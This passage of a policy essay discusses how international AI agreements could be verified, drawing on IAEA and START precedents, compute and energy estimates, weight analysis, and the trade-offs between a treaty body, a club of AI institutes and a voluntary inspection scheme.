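For AI, Baker suggests building verification mechanisms into the most advanced chips. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were there and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand later. The IAEA's inspections covered only research reactors at first and later spread to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

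*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to find unauthorised training runs and data centres. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or how they are used.

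Of the ten methods, the inspection of developers comes closest to a laboratory's work. Inspectors would interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and perhaps review code. None of the methods involves analyzing model weights or having several laboratories repeat the same examination. So neither this list nor Baker's plan for chips amounts to a split-sample network like the IAEA's. Wasil and colleagues also leave for future work the design of the institution and its response to a violation.

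Their methods, such as energy monitoring, would still make up for a weakness of weight analysis, which can trace a model's ancestry but can't show how much computing went into it. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 10²⁵ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in four days. An electricity meter can therefore show that a site could have done such a run, but not whether it trained a model or answered customers' questions. If a laboratory also found that the developer's newest model was unrelated to any declared one, inspectors would have a much better reason to ask what the site had been doing.

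Wasil and colleagues hope that each method will catch what the others miss, but one evasion may defeat several methods at once. They mention that a state could put a data centre inside a power plant to hide its electricity use, or pump its heat into a large body of water to hide it from infrared cameras. Many power plants stand beside rivers or the sea, so a state could do both at one site. Neither step would remove the different kind of trace that stored weights leave.

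Work from 2025 and 2026 deals more directly with access to models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose running fixed tests on computers that both sides have secured. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours keeping weights in a few monitored places. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors account for a company's computing over several years. A laboratory network could use any of these arrangements to gain access to closed weights, but it would still need somebody to choose the laboratories, prepare the blind controls and decide what to do when two results conflict.

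### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers supply laboratories and sit on the Board. With AI, the countries that would most need inspecting are the United States and China. Both can veto Security Council resolutions, so the IAEA's last resort of referring a country to the Council would be useless against either of them.

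A closer precedent is the series of START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces. A joint commission handled disputes by consensus, so neither side could outvote the other. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the last treaty, New START, six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. An AI agreement between rivals could collapse in the same way. But a state that stops inspections at least gives the others a warning, and laboratories would keep whatever they had already learned. If weight files from earlier inspections stayed under joint seal, the network could re-examine them with better methods, provided both sides still allowed it.

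Critics can also point out that nobody has agreed on what to look for, and that a computing threshold soon becomes outdated. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in three years, and the old threshold would no longer cover it. Baker proposes updating the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Governments could also adopt a rule that laboratories can check more easily, requiring developers of models above a certain number of weights to state which earlier model, if any, each one descends from. A laboratory can count the weights exactly and test the stated ancestry. The rule would miss small models trained with a lot of computing, so it couldn't replace a computing threshold.

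Neutral experts may also be hard to find. Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them, and most of those companies are American or Chinese. The IAEA manages a similar problem by comparing results from laboratories with different loyalties, and an AI network could do the same. Weight analysis can also be done with little inside knowledge. HonestAGI published its accusation against Huawei four days after Pangu's release, using only public files. The dispute that followed was over what the result meant, so a network should probably give finding neutral evaluators priority over finding neutral laboratory analysts.

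Commercial secrecy has stopped verification before. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed method for checking the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for companies' proprietary information. The treaty still has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed it. Baker replies that states have accepted serious intrusions when the stakes seemed high enough. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the two superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. This only partly answers the concern about secrecy. Knowing where a missile is doesn't let anyone copy it, but someone who has a model's weights can copy the model, so closed weights would probably still have to stay on the developer's premises. Baker also concedes that states currently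 care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and would tolerate less trouble and expense for it.

A laboratory that started qualifying in December 2026 and took as long as the IAEA's laboratories do would be ready between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. By then, its methods might be useless on the models in use. However, much of the delay for nuclear laboratories comes from making and shipping radioactive test samples, whereas test models can be sent as files.

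A network could also split qualification in two, checking a laboratory's staff, security and record-keeping every few years and retesting the analysis programs every few months on newly trained models. Retesting on 300 small models would cost about $50,000 in computing, by the earlier estimate. Getting security clearances and setting up guarded rooms would still take time.

### A treaty body, a club or a voluntary scheme

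Governments could set up a treaty organisation like the IAEA, or let the existing institutes form an association of laboratories. They could also start with a voluntary scheme that examines open-weight models and any closed models that developers choose to submit.

| | Treaty body | Club of institutes | Voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed weights | A legal right in every member state | Whatever each member's laws and companies allow | Only if the developer agrees |
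| Declarations | Compulsory | Members could pool what their own governments collect | The developer's public account of the model |
| Who keeps the codes and controls | An international secretariat | One member on behalf of the others | The organisation that runs the scheme |
| Who receives the findings | A board of states | The members | Probably the public |
| Both the US and China? | Only if both join | Not with the present members | Possible without a treaty |
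| Likely start | After years of negotiation | Within a year or two, if members agree | Almost at once |

The voluntary scheme would be weakest against the developers it most needs to check, because they could choose not to submit their models. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 closed models come from undeclared training, and honest developers submit 90 percent of their models while dishonest ones submit 20 percent. The laboratories would then receive only two of the ten, and with a method that detects 90 percent of such models, they would find one or two.

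The scheme would still provide some information about the models it did not cover. Eight of the 107 missing models, or about 7 percent, would come from undeclared training, compared with 1 percent of all the models. Refusing to take part would therefore be a reason to look more closely, but treating it as proof would be unfair, since the other 99 missing models would not come from undeclared training. Refusal would also be a weaker signal if many honest companies refused because they feared theft.

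A club of institutes could do better if its members gave one another some of their domestic powers. For instance, the European Commission could appoint experts from other members' institutes when it evaluates a model, and Britain or Singapore could hold the blind controls. The club could build a record of error rates without waiting for a treaty. But its members would mostly be checking American and European companies, whose governments might object to inspections that Chinese competitors didn't face. The club could first invite Chinese laboratories to join test rounds on open-weight models, which wouldn't require anyone to reveal secrets, and discuss closed models later.

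Only a treaty body could demand a model from a developer that refused, and even then the developer's government would have to enforce the demand. Such a body could also take decades to become effective. The IAEA had existed for 34 years when it learned from Iraq how much its inspectors were missing, and it took another five years to make environmental sampling routine. An AI treaty that copied the IAEA of 1957 would begin by checking only what developers declared. To avoid that mistake, negotiators would have to include from the start a right to investigate undeclared training, which is probably the power that governments would be least willing to grant.
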